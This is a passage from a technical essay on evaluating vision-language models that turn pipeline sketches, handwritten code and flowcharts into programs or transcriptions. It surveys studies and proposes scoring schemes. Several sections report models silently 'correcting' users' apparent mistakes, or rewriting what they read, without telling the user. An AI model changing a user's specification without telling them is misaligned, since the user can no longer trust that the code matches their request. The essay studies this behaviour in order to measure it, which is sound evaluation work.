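A user who draws a 65/35 split or an extra box probably means it. But people also make mistakes they would correct if someone pointed them out. Participant P13, for example, labelled the wrong variable as the target. GPT-4o repeated that mistake, which Gomes and colleagues take as evidence that the model worked from the sketch.

### What a copied mistake proves

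Nearly all published solutions to a famous exercise predict the same column, so a model that wrote the notebook from memory would hardly ever pick another one. If the sketch names the wrong target column and the model copies it, that is much stronger evidence that the model read the sketch than if it copies a 75/25 train/test split.

If a mistake in the sketch is a common one, reproducing it doesn't show that the model followed the sketch. For example, many beginners rescale their columns before they split the rows, so the scaling uses information from the test rows. A model that has learned from their notebooks may write the steps in that order whatever the sketch shows. The evaluator should check a mistake like any other deviation, by erasing it from the sketch and counting how often the model makes it anyway.

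P13 probably wrote the wrong target as text, since there is hardly any other way to name a column on a whiteboard. To repeat the mistake, GPT-4o had to read the column name, connect it with a word like "target", and put it in the right place in the code. A model that copied each label separately would have written the same target as one that understood the whole analysis and deferred to the user, so the example does not show that GPT-4o understood the pipeline.

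The study's automated judge compared notebooks with the assigned task, so P13's notebook should have lost credit for its target. A standard solution that ignored the label would have kept that credit. Measuring accuracy against the task therefore rewards *silent correction*, in which a model replaces an apparent mistake with the usual form without telling the user.

### Mistakes in handwritten work

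Silent correction is easier to measure in transcription than in sketch-to-code, because a correct transcription contains exactly what is on the page. Islam, Doumbouya and colleagues (2024), in *Handwritten Code Recognition for Pen-and-Paper CS Education*, collected photographs of 55 handwritten Python programs. Eleven contained logical errors, most of which the researchers had planted. In their most accurate method, a commercial text-recognition service transcribed the page, an algorithm restored the indentation, and a language model corrected the recognition errors under strict instructions not to fix the logic.

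This method got about 5.3% of characters wrong and fixed the logic of one of the 11 faulty programs. The student had written `if number / 2 != 0`, and the language model changed `/` to `%`, which gives the remainder, so the line correctly tests whether a number is odd. The count of fixed programs excludes indentation repairs, but some versions of the system also corrected a student's indentation mistake, which matters because indentation affects what a Python program does.

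A more elaborate prompt told the language model to undo any logical fixes it had made. This eliminated the fixes but raised the character error rate to 8.5%. In the odd-number program, the language model kept the recognition service's misreading of the division sign as a 1. A transcription without logical fixes can therefore still differ from the original. GPT-4V, an early image-reading model, transcribed the photographs directly with a 6.0% character error rate and a reported 5% rate of logical fixes.

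The most accurate method also preserved a faulty leap-year test that accepted every year divisible by four, including 1900. Islam and colleagues note that the language model could certainly have written the correct test. Language models can thus preserve a familiar mistake, but 11 programs are too few to estimate how often they do. One correction in 11 programs is compatible with a true correction rate anywhere from below 1% to about 40%.

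Models seem to correct drawings more than written code. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 VLMs questions about 2,030 images of pupils' handwritten and hand-drawn answers to maths problems. Every model described work with mistakes less accurately than correct work on the same problem, by about 6 to 10 percentage points. The gap persisted when one of the researchers neatly redrew 336 of the answers, so messy handwriting can't be the main cause.

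For four of the models, the researchers checked whether wrong descriptions of pupils' incorrect work matched what most pupils who solved the same problem had drawn. They did in 29–35% of cases. For example, one pupil drew 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, and a model reported nine, the number in a correct solution. Some questions encouraged such answers because they rested on a false assumption, such as a question about how many dots were in an array that the pupil had not drawn. But the squares are reasonably comparable to an extra or missing box in a pipeline sketch, where the model has no label to copy.

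### Scrambled words

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured silent correction under tighter control. Its benchmark, FaithC4, contains 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. The researchers altered about 5% of the characters by shuffling letters within words, inserting random characters or inserting similar-looking ones. They then rendered the text as clean, legible page images. A faithful transcription keeps a misspelling such as "prbolem" instead of correcting it to "problem".

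They tested 15 systems, including two traditional text-recognition programs, which identify characters without a large language model. They asked the general-purpose models for all the text and did not mention errors. The table gives results for English documents with shuffled letters. The last column is the product of the other two.

| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of these errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words restored, approximately |
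|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

Restored words made up 27.35% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors on scrambled words. Lee and colleagues report this as 27.4% of all the scrambled words, but the categories in their breakdown add up to 100% and don't include correct transcriptions. Most models restored few scrambled words, though restoration accounted for more than half of olmOCR-2's errors. Tesseract restored none. Gemini 3 Flash also restored none, so a VLM doesn't have to rewrite what it reads.

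The altered words also led to errors elsewhere on the page. When documents contained scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on *unaltered* words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%, and olmOCR-2's rose from 0.42% to 3.76%. Gemini 3 Flash's rose only from 0.35% to 0.41%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the rewriting and these wider errors have a common cause. One mistake on a whiteboard is much less disruptive than more than 40 scrambled words on a page, but an evaluator should still check whether a mistake in one box changes the code for the others.

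To investigate the cause, the researchers highlighted one word per page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B, "What is the highlighted word in this document?" It restored 4.9% of scrambled words (20 of 409), 6.0% of words with lookalike letters, and none of those with random letters, which offer no clue to the original word. Among scrambled words, it restored 8–10% of those with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none of the 138 longer ones.

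The model processes its input in 36 successive layers. For each word, the researchers also compared each layer's outputs for the original and altered versions, just before the model began its answer. The outputs were almost identical up to layer 12 and then became less similar. In the final layer, their similarity averaged 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalike letters and 0.32 for random letters, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Of the 20 restored words, 19 were in the quarter of scrambled words with the highest similarity in the final layer.

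Lee and colleagues conclude that the model rewrites a word when the change hardly alters the word's internal representation. That fits the results for short words, where shuffling moves fewer letters. But the final layer largely determines the first token of the answer. If the model is about to write "problem" for both versions, the final-layer outputs will be similar, so the similarity may only show that the model is about to rewrite the word, not why it does so.

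They also argue that the model detects the altered word but fails to act on it. Their evidence is that altered words received more attention than the originals in several layers, including 2.14 times as much for scrambled words in one early layer. But that figure is an average over all scrambled words, and the model restored only one in 20. Attention was slightly lower in the quarter that contained nearly all the restored words than in the other quarters, so the model may have detected many altered words but not the ones it restored.

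FaithC4 is most relevant to misspelt labels. A user who writes `Survied` on a whiteboard may get `Survived` in the code, which is helpful unless the data file contains the same misspelling. The benchmark used printed text and did not test code, so its rates are only a rough guide even for spelling. They are of little use for understanding P13's mistake, which was presumably a correctly spelt column name in the wrong role.

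### Copy, correct or flag

The best reason to copy an apparent mistake is that the assistant may be wrong to think it is one. For example, a Titanic pipeline might reasonably predict `Age` to fill in missing ages, even though `Age` looks like the wrong target. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reports that models that had to explain and fix code tended to treat programs that already met the requirements as defective, and then made unnecessary and incorrect changes.

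In some settings, the mistake is worth keeping. Islam and colleagues object to silent fixes because such fixes can give students the answer. They make an exception for syntax errors such as a forgotten colon, which teachers often explain by showing the correction. A historian also needs a document's original words, including the typist's errors.

But copying the mistake can produce a program that runs without errors and does the wrong analysis. A misspelt column name usually causes an error message, whereas a wrong target variable still produces a trained model and a convincing chart. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) treats this behaviour as a weakness of code models, which often follow a false premise in the prompt without pointing it out.

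Correction makes most sense when only one repair is plausible. If the sketch refers to a column called `Survied` and the file has `Survived` but no `Survied`, almost any user would want the code to use `Survived`. In other cases, a silent correction takes a decision away from the user, who may not notice the change. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 participants write Python programs with a language model. Those who had not spelled out how the program should behave overestimated the correctness of the model's code by about 23 percentage points. People this overconfident are unlikely to check every line against their sketch, though the experiment did not test silent corrections.

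Copying the mistake and flagging it warns the user but leaves the decision to them. Each warning takes the user's attention, though, and users will soon ignore warnings from an assistant that questions every unusual choice. A grading system in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that warnings can be selective. A VLM first transcribed students' handwritten solutions to circuit problems, and the system then looked for transcription errors. When it couldn't confidently tell a transcription error from a student's own mistake, it sent the solution to a teaching assistant. This happened for only 3.3% or 4.4% of solutions, depending on the VLM. After the flagged solutions were regraded, most of them by a language model, exact agreement with expert grades rose from 69.91% to 74.42% for one VLM and from 66.87% to 75.76% for the other.

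A coding assistant should sensibly default to copying and flagging any apparent mistake that changes what the program computes, and to correcting obvious spelling slips with a short note. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o wrote a short explanation above each piece of code in the notebook, which could have included these flags and notes. One participant, P11, also wanted to resolve misunderstandings through "some kind of back and forth interaction". A conversational assistant could ask about the target before writing any code, which the study's one-button plug-in did not allow.

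### How the prompt changes the test

Correcting a mistake in the sketch is a failure if the prompt tells the model to preserve mistakes, but it is required if the prompt tells the model to correct them. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (2025), for example, tells the model to return a corrected version of a handwritten solution, or "NA" if it finds no error. If the prompt doesn't mention mistakes, as in the 2024 study, the result shows only what the model tends to do.

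Instructions to preserve mistakes help only partly. Lee and colleagues added a warning that the document might contain typos, along with an instruction not to fix them. For Qwen3-VL-4B, this roughly halved the increase in word errors caused by scrambling, from 2.04 to 1.07 percentage points. But the word error rate on unaltered documents rose from 0.29% to 0.66%, possibly because the warning biased the model toward reading correct words as typos.

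Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) found inconsistent behaviour under a similar instruction in *When Low CER is Not Enough*. They tested text-recognition systems on 175 pages from Uruguay's military dictatorship, most of them typewritten. They told the systems that accepted free-form prompts to preserve the spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text as illegible. One version of Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling *avejas* but kept another, *permamentes*. Several models replaced names in clearly legible text with other plausible names, or filled unreadable areas with invented words. The paper gives examples of these errors but no rates. The same version of Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median character error rate of all the systems, 1.72%, so a good overall score can hide such changes.

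The scoring has to match the instruction too. In *OmniHandwritingOCR*, Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026) kept misspellings and miscopied numbers in the reference transcriptions of the student work they collected, so a model loses credit for correcting them. The same output would score higher against corrected references.

Different prompts can also distort a comparison between models. Sun and colleagues told two Qwen3-VL models to "PRESERVE ERRORS" and transcribe a student's mistakes exactly. They asked the Gemini, GPT and Claude models for accuracy but didn't give them this rule, and encouraged them to use the original problem to interpret the handwriting. Gemini 3 Pro still made errors in fewer solutions (37.62%) than the larger Qwen model (61.72%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made errors in more (80.70%). These figures don't show the rule's effect, because no model received both prompts.

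An evaluator should therefore run the same model on the same sketch with three prompts: one that doesn't mention mistakes, one that asks the model to preserve them, and one that asks it to correct them.

### Scoring a sketch with the wrong target

Suppose the invented table of ferry bookings has two yes-or-no columns, `deposit` and `cancelled`. The evaluator draws a pipeline with the heading "Who will cancel?" and boxes for loading the table, choosing the target, splitting the rows, training a random forest and drawing a confusion matrix. The second box is labelled "target: deposit". The program runs with either column as the target, but the heading indicates that the user meant `cancelled`.

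The evaluator records which column the program actually predicts and whether the notebook points out the conflict.

| Column predicted | Notebook points out the conflict? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `deposit` | no | followed |
| `deposit` | yes | followed and flagged |
| `cancelled` | no | silent correction |
| `cancelled` | yes | open correction |
| another column | yes or no | other error |
| none, because the model asks which column to use | yes | asked |

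The notebook counts as pointing out the conflict only if it mentions that the sketch names `deposit` as the target although the heading is about cancellations. "We now predict `cancelled`" is not enough, because it doesn't reveal that the target has changed. A general reminder to check the column names is not enough either. If the explanation names one column and the code predicts the other, the evaluator goes by the code and notes the contradiction separately.

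Two more sketches serve as controls. One keeps the heading but changes the label to "target: cancelled", to check that the model can write the intended program. The other keeps the label "target: deposit" but changes the heading to "Who paid a deposit?", which makes the label correct. A warning about the target in either control is a false alarm.

In a hypothetical set of 50 runs with the faulty sketch, the model follows it without comment 20 times, follows and flags it 15 times, corrects it silently 10 times and corrects it openly 5 times. It has then followed the label in 70% of runs and told the user about the problem in 40%. A single accuracy score would be 70% if measured against the sketch or 30% if measured against the intended task, and neither would measure how often the model told the user.

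An open correction is better evidence of reading than a silent one, because the model has to name the label it is replacing. In the ten silent corrections, the model may have noticed the mistake and fixed it, or missed the label and inferred the target from the heading. The prompt that asks the model to preserve mistakes helps separate these explanations. If the model now predicts `deposit` in nearly every run, it can read the label, and most of the earlier silent corrections were probably deliberate repairs. If it still predicts `cancelled` about as often, it may be unable to read the label or unable to set its expectations aside.

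## Telling a misread sketch from a return to the default

If a sketch shows a test share of 0.35 and the notebook uses 0.2, an evaluator can't tell from the code alone whether the model misread the sketch or returned to the default. Testing the model's reading and coding separately can help distinguish the two.

### Why a deviation goes missing

When the code uses a common default in place of an element in the sketch, there are at least three possible causes. The model may have failed to read the element, perhaps because the handwriting was poor or an arrow was faint. It may have read the element and overridden it, or it may have been unable to write the code. For example, a model that can't program quantile regression may use linear regression instead, which looks like a preference for the default.

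Code that contains the default where the sketch shows a deviation is a *reversion*. Code that contains neither the drawn element nor the default, because the model misidentified what was drawn, is a *misreading*. The cause isn't always clear from the output alone, because a model that can't read a label may also fill the gap with the default. The evaluator therefore needs to know at which stage the model lost the drawn value, as well as what replaced it.

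### Testing reading and coding separately

The evaluator runs the same task in four ways, each time in a new session and with several repeats:

1. *Direct generation.* The model receives the sketch and writes the code.
2. *Text control.* The model receives the same specification as typed text, without the sketch, and writes the code.
3. *Transcription.* The model receives the sketch and writes down what it shows, without writing any code.
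4. *Code from a corrected transcription.* A person compares the transcription with the sketch and fixes the errors. The model then writes code from the corrected text, without the sketch.

A typed version of the sketch should be no more explicit than the drawing. For a labelled box, "Split the rows, test share 0.35" is a fair equivalent, but "Use 0.35 instead of the usual 0.2" is too explicit because it states that the value is unusual. Arrows are harder to match, since any typed version has to put the order of the steps into words.

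The evaluator should prompt the model to transcribe every label and connection exactly as drawn, including apparent mistakes, and to mark anything illegible. The person correcting the transcription changes only its errors and keeps the model's wording and layout. The evaluator also has the model write code from the uncorrected transcription to see what difference the corrections make.

The table applies when direct generation has missed a deviation. "Drawn" means that the output contains the element in the sketch.

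| Code from typed text | Transcription | Code from corrected transcription | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| drawn | something else | drawn | misreading |
| drawn | default | drawn | the default replaced the drawn element during reading |
| drawn | drawn | drawn | the model can read and code the element, but loses it when it does both at once |
| default | drawn | default | override during coding, or inability to code the element |
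| faulty code | drawn | faulty code | inability to code the element |
| drawn | drawn | default | the transcription's wording or layout obscures the element |

In the fourth row, the evaluator can tell the two explanations apart by asking for that step alone. If the model writes a working quantile regression on request but uses linear regression in the full pipeline, it has overridden the instruction.

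The third row is the hardest to interpret. Asking for a transcription directs the model to the labels, so a correct transcription shows that the model can read them, but not that it did so while writing the program. It may have overridden the label or given it too little weight, much as models in CounterCount paid less attention to the relevant part of the image when they answered wrongly.

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a similar sequence of tests for factual questions about photographs. They first discarded every question that any of their four models could answer when shown a white image instead of the photograph. They then checked whether a model recognised the subject by asking whether the photograph showed the correct subject and, separately, whether it showed each of three incorrect ones. If the model passed this check but answered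 the original question wrongly, they repeated the question with the subject named.

One model, for example, recognised a pale tussock moth, an Asian and European species, but placed it on the East Coast of North America. On 13–21% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, the model recognised the subject but answered correctly only when the question named it. Those cases resemble the third row of the table. The researchers warn that their categories describe test results and do not establish the cause of each error. The same caution applies to the decision table.

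An evaluator could adapt the recognition check by asking the model whether the test share in the sketch is 0.35, and then asking the same about 0.2, 0.25 and 0.85. This is easier for the model than transcription because one of the questions contains the right value, so it works best as a follow-up when a transcription is wrong.

### A test share of 0.35

Suppose the sketch of the ferry-bookings pipeline has "test 0.35" beside the split box. Runs with the number erased have already shown that the model's default is 0.2. The evaluator then runs each stage 20 times, with these invented results:

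| Stage | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code directly from the sketch | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Code from typed text | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Transcription | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Code from uncorrected transcriptions | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| Code from corrected transcriptions | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The model usually read the handwritten 3 in 0.35 as an 8, and its transcriptions never contained 0.2. A test share of 0.85 would leave only 15% of the rows for training, and a model given this odd value generally replaced it with 0.2. The first row alone would therefore suggest that the model reverted to its default in 14 of 20 runs. With typed text or a corrected transcription, it always wrote 0.35, so it could code that value and had no tendency to override it.

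This pattern matches the first row of the decision table. The code reverts to the default, but the reversion began with a misreading of the sketch. The direct runs and the runs from uncorrected transcriptions gave nearly the same counts, so the reversion probably also began with a misreading when the model went straight from sketch to code.

To confirm this, the evaluator edits the photograph to make the 3 clearer and changes nothing else. If direct generation now gives 0.35 in nearly every run, the unclear handwriting caused the error. If the model transcribes 0.35 correctly but still writes 0.2 in direct generation, the case moves to the third row. If the original transcriptions had contained 0.2 instead of 0.85, the case would have belonged in the second row, because the model would have substituted the default while reading the sketch.

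### Sketches of mechanical systems

*Perception Before Simulation* (Möltner, Manzl and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of text and sketches as input for code. It tested whether VLMs can turn a sketch of a mechanical system into a program that simulates how the system's connected bodies move. The 23 systems included a single flying mass, pendulums, a four-bar linkage and a beam bridge, and an expert wrote a reference program for each. The researchers generated five random sets of values per system for quantities such as masses, distances and forces, which gave 115 tasks. Software produced an annotated sketch for each task.

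The researchers tested 12 open-weight VLMs, whose weights anyone can download. In direct generation, the VLM wrote the program from the sketch. In a two-stage version, the VLM wrote a structured description of the sketch, and a separate language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote the program from that description. This coding model was the same throughout and couldn't process images. For the text control, it received an expert's typed description of the system.

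| Input | Route to the program | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Text | straight to the coding model | 94.8% |
| Sketch and text | VLM's description, then the coding model | 78.2% |
| Sketch and text | VLM writes the program | 70.2% |
| Sketch | VLM's description, then the coding model | 48.0% |
| Sketch | VLM writes the program | 23.9% |

The coding model could evidently write nearly all these programs from an accurate description, but success fell by almost half when a VLM wrote the description from a sketch. Claude Opus 5, a proprietary model that wrote the code itself in both conditions, solved all 115 tasks from text but only 91 (79.1%) from the sketch, so a lack of coding skill is unlikely to explain its 24 failures.

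Möltner and colleagues go too far when they attribute the whole loss in the two-stage version to the VLM misreading the sketch. With the same coding model, success was still about 17 points below 94.8% when the VLM had the complete typed description next to the sketch and didn't need to read anything from the drawing. Some of the loss must come from rewriting the information as a structured description, or from the sketch interfering with the text.

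The advantage of two stages over direct generation also has more than one cause. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 1.7% to 75.7% with two stages, but it was also poor at writing these programs. Given both sketch and text, it succeeded on 47.8% of tasks when it wrote the code and 92.2% when the coding model did. Among the strongest VLMs, Qwen3.6-27B rose only slightly with the extra stage, from 66.1% to 68.7%, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 74.8% to 67.0%.

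### The element checklist

Before describing a sketch, the VLM in the two-stage version had to choose which of eleven element types the sketch contained, such as a point mass, a spring-damper or a distance constraint. The prompt described how each type is drawn, for example a zigzag line for a spring-damper and a plain bar for a distance constraint. The VLM then received templates for only the types it had chosen.

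The researchers repeated the experiment without this checklist, and with ordinary prose in place of the structured description. These are the averages of the 12 models' scores:

| Description | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 48.0% | 24.6% |
| Prose | 54.7% | 42.9% |

Without the checklist, a structured description was hardly better than direct generation. Möltner and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the checklist and not from the structured format. The prose results support their conclusion about the format, but prose without a checklist still did 19 points better than direct generation, which suggests that the checklist isn't the whole explanation. A plain written transcription therefore seems better for diagnosis than a strict format.

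A checklist for pipeline sketches might include loading a file, splitting the rows, training a model and drawing a plot. It could help a model notice small elements, but it could also suggest steps that the user left out on purpose. For example, a model may tick "train-test split" because most pipelines have one. An evaluator who uses a checklist should include some uncommon elements and test it on sketches with missing steps.

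### Four checks and the errors they find

Möltner and colleagues applied four checks in a fixed order. The program first had to run to the end. Its structure then had to match the reference program, with the same types of component connected in the same way. Next, values such as masses and positions had to agree to within about 0.01%. Finally, the simulated motion had to match.

The order prevents a wrong program from passing just because it happens to give the right result. In free fall without air resistance, for example, a body's mass doesn't affect its motion, so a program with the wrong mass would pass a test of motion alone. The researchers judged the beam bridge only on whether its program ran and on its motion, because its structure was too large to compare.

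Each failed program fell into one of three categories: execution error, wrong structure or wrong values. In the two-stage version, 91.6% of programs ran, 68.3% also had the right structure, and 48.1% had the right values too. When the structure and values were right, the motion almost always matched. Most failures were therefore in the structure or values, which the VLM had to take from the sketch. In direct generation, execution errors were the largest category, so many programs failed before anyone could compare their structure with the sketch.

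The categories do not record whether a wrong value was the common one. Suppose a sketch gave gravity as 1.62 m/s², the value on the Moon. A program with 9.81, the usual value on Earth, would count as having wrong values, and so would a program with 1.82, although 9.81 looks like a return to the default and 1.82 looks like a misreading. If a program has a rigid rod where the sketch shows a spring, the model may have misread the zigzag line or defaulted to the more familiar kind of pendulum. The study therefore doesn't measure how often models returned to a default.

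The prompt may also have prevented some reversions, because it told the models to accept the direction of gravity as drawn. Each program is counted only under the first check it fails, so a program with the wrong structure may also contain wrong values that nobody counted. The researchers have published their code, prompts and sketches, so someone could rerun the tests, erase individual values from the sketches to find each model's defaults, and compare those defaults with the wrong values in the programs.

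### Smaller, rotated and hand-drawn sketches

The researchers also tested four of the VLMs on sketches that were made harder to read. In the two-stage version, success stayed near 59% as the sketches were shrunk to 70% of their original size. It fell to 33.9% at 30% of the original size and to 4.1% at 20%, where the labels were no longer legible. Tilting the sketch by up to 10 degrees lowered success only slightly, but a tilt of 45 degrees in either direction cut it from 57.6% to about 30%.

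When the VLMs also had the typed description and wrote the programs themselves, neither change mattered. Success stayed between 83.9% and 89.3% at every size, even when the sketch was illegible. These models apparently took almost everything they needed from the text.

An evaluator could shrink the sketch. If the model replaces "0.35" with 0.2 more often as the label becomes illegible, it is probably filling in what it can't read. If it writes 0.2 just as often when the label is large and clear, poor legibility is a less likely cause.

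Three people each drew eight of the mechanical systems on a tablet to test the method on real drawings. Qwen3-VL-32B, working in two stages, succeeded on eight, six and seven of the eight drawings in the three sets, compared with seven of the eight computer-generated sketches. Direct generation succeeded on two in every set. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers had used the first set while developing their method, and the other two people copied its layout. The drawings also included no whiteboard photographs with glare, crossings-out or cramped notes.

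### Flowcharts as input for code

Most flowchart studies lack the controls needed to explain a failure. *Flow2Code* compared 13 models that wrote programs directly from flowcharts. When the boxes contained code, Gemini 2.0 succeeded on its first attempt 80.48% of the time, GPT-4o 75.43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50.43%. The study did not test a typed version of the flowcharts, so Claude's lower score could come from errors in reading the flowcharts or in writing the code. The flowcharts also came from published solutions to well-known programming exercises, so the models may have written some correct programs from memory. Average scores were lower when the boxes contained plain English, perhaps because the models had to work out the code instead of copying it.

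*Exploring the Potential of Program Flowcharts on Code Generation Using Multimodal LLMs* (Toi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on programming-contest problems given as text, with or without a flowchart. Accuracy was 74.93% with the text alone and 85.11% with the flowchart. Software had drawn each flowchart from a correct solution, so the image contained most of the answer. Flowcharts with nearly all the detail removed gave no benefit (71.93%), which suggests GPT-4o took useful information from the detailed ones.

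Even when the image contained a complete solution, GPT-4o solved only 55.5% of the hardest problems. It may have misread the flowchart, produced its own solution instead of following it, or made a coding error. Toi and colleagues tested neither the flowchart on its own nor a typed version of it, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

*Beyond End-to-End VLMs* (Ye, Dash and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger design that examines reading and reasoning separately, although its models answered questions about flowcharts rather than writing programs. A VLM first converted the flowchart into Graphviz, a text format that lists every box and connection, and a language model then answered from the text. With GPT-4o in both roles, accuracy rose from 65.69% to 80.10%. Replacing GPT-4o's Graphviz with a correct version raised it to 85.39%.

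The effect was clearest for questions about structure, such as the number of boxes or the shortest path between two of them. For these, GPT-4o could also use software functions that counted boxes and found paths, which left it little reasoning to do. It scored 83.23% with its own transcription and 99.76% with the correct one, so nearly all its errors on these questions came from transcription. This is the same comparison as the one between uncorrected and corrected transcriptions of a pipeline sketch.

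### Workflows drawn by hand

StarFlow, the study of office workflows, found that GPT-4o scored lower on hand-drawn diagrams than on screenshots or computer-generated diagrams. Its average similarity to the correct workflow was 0.836 for screenshots and 0.734 for computer-generated diagrams, but 0.659 for whiteboard drawings, of which there were only 37, and 0.640 for drawings on paper. After training on such workflows, the open model Pixtral 12B reached at least 0.895 on every type. Bechard and colleagues link the lower scores for hand-drawn diagrams to the difficulty of reading handwriting.

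The researchers also describe a possible return to a default. Given a blackboard sketch, GPT-4o chose a generic table called `activity`, which they interpret as a fallback when it was unsure of the right name. But the drawing may not have made the name clear, in which case GPT-4o was filling a gap rather than overriding the user. In another example, GPT-4o and the specially trained Pixtral both turned a timer in the middle of a process into the trigger that starts it. The models may have imposed a familiar form, since timers often start workflows, or they may have misread the diagram. A transcription would have helped show which happened.

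Unlike the mechanical study, StarFlow found that an intermediate description made the results worse. GPT-4o first summarised the sketch in words, then wrote an outline from the summary and filled in the details. Its similarity score fell from 0.786 to 0.727 when the score excluded each step's settings, and from 0.707 to 0.647 when it included them. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about which score includes the settings, but its breakdown by drawing type fits the lower one.) Bechard and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated, since any detail missing from the summary was also missing from the later steps.

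The difference probably arises because a summary condenses the drawing, whereas the Graphviz texts and the mechanical descriptions were meant to record every element. An evaluator should therefore ask for a complete transcription, because a model may read a label correctly and still leave it out of a summary as a minor detail.

### When the transcription corrects the sketch

Transcribing first also gives the model another chance to change what the user drew. Ye and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and traced most of them to the transcription. Many involved decision boxes with several arrows, but another common cause was that the model reworded labels without being asked. The coding stage can't recover the original labels because it no longer has the image.

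Transcribing the image first may hurt weaker models more than it helps them. Qwen2-VL-7B answered 53.42% of the flowchart questions correctly from the image and 48.43% from its own Graphviz transcription. Testing only the second route would have understated how well the model understood flowcharts. For a tool that works directly from the sketch, evaluators should therefore keep direct generation as the main result and use the other runs to explain its errors.

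Someone who knows the intended values should check the transcriptions by hand, at least for the elements that matter to the test. Automatic checks can reduce the work. *An Online Reference-Free Evaluation Framework for Flowchart Image-to-Code Generation* combines text recognition, which finds labels missing from the output, with a second check for elements that the image doesn't support. Traditional text recognition gives a useful second reading of the sketch because it isn't biased toward common pipeline settings such as an 80/20 split. However, it may misread handwriting, and it can't check the direction of arrows.

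## Measuring image dependence from inside the model

The tests so far use only what a model writes. An evaluator who can run the model on their own hardware can also see the probability it gives each token and the intermediate values it computes. These can reveal that a sketch affected the model's computation even when the effect was too weak to change the code.

### Image gain

*Image gain* measures how much more probable the image makes a token. The evaluator has the model write a notebook from a sketch, then feeds the finished notebook back through the model twice, once with the sketch and once without. The model writes nothing new in these passes. At each position, it only computes the probability of the token that is already there:

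gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt, earlier tokens) − log p(t | prompt, earlier tokens)

The notebook has to stay fixed because a model without the sketch would soon write a different program, and the two sets of tokens would no longer line up.

Suppose the sketch says "test 0.35" and the notebook contains `test_size=0.35`. With natural logarithms and invented probabilities, the gains are:

| Code | Probability with the sketch | Probability without it | Gain |
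|---|---|---|---|
| the digits `0.35` | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| `import pandas as pd` | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The sketch made the digits 18 times as probable but barely changed the probability of the import. A model usually splits each piece of code like these into several tokens, but the evaluator can add up the gains of successive tokens and treat the piece as a unit.

The import's gain was close to its maximum. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the import could gain at most −log 0.97, or 0.03, even if the user had written "pandas" on the whiteboard and the model had read it perfectly. A low gain on a predictable token means that the model could have written it without the sketch, but it isn't evidence that the model ignored the sketch.

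Ordinary text shows the same pattern. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) used nearly the same formula, but scored a reference answer instead of the model's own output and replaced the image with a heavily blurred one. In descriptions of photographs, "black" had a gain of 6.08 and "white" 3.59, compared with 0.03 for "a" and 0.01 for "of". *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without the image. It found that a small minority of tokens in solutions to visual maths problems depended strongly on the image, and that numbers and geometric terms depended on it more than most tokens.

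An average over a whole notebook would therefore mostly reflect imports and other routine code. The evaluator should report the gain for each element under test, measured where the element first appears. If the model has already written the comment "hold out 35% for testing", the digits in the next line are easy to predict without the sketch. The gain will then be high for the comment and low for the digits, even though the number came from the whiteboard. This problem would arise often in the notebooks from the 2024 study, which had a short explanation above each piece of code.

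### Scrambled Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, combined image gain with a behavioural test. They had five open-weight VLMs and two traditional text-recognition programs, Tesseract and Kraken, transcribe printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. Three of the VLMs specialise in transcription, and the other two are general-purpose Qwen models.

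For the behavioural test, the researchers scrambled texts by changing either the order of the words or the letters within and between words, then rendered them as page images. A system that follows the page should copy the scrambled text as it appears. The first column below gives the median character error rate on 90 real Greek pages. The other columns show how many percentage points the error rate rose for the median page or paragraph under the heaviest scrambling.

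| System | Real Greek pages | Greek, words reordered | Greek, letters scrambled | Arabic, letters scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1% | +0.05 | +2.79 | +2.53 |
| Tesseract | 7.5% | −0.01 | +6.05 | +5.65 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | +0.20 | +12.61 | +14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | +0.17 | +12.62 | +23.56 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | +0.62 | +17.09 | +11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | +0.44 | +16.85 | +10.55 |
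| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | +0.35 | +42.45 | +26.24 |

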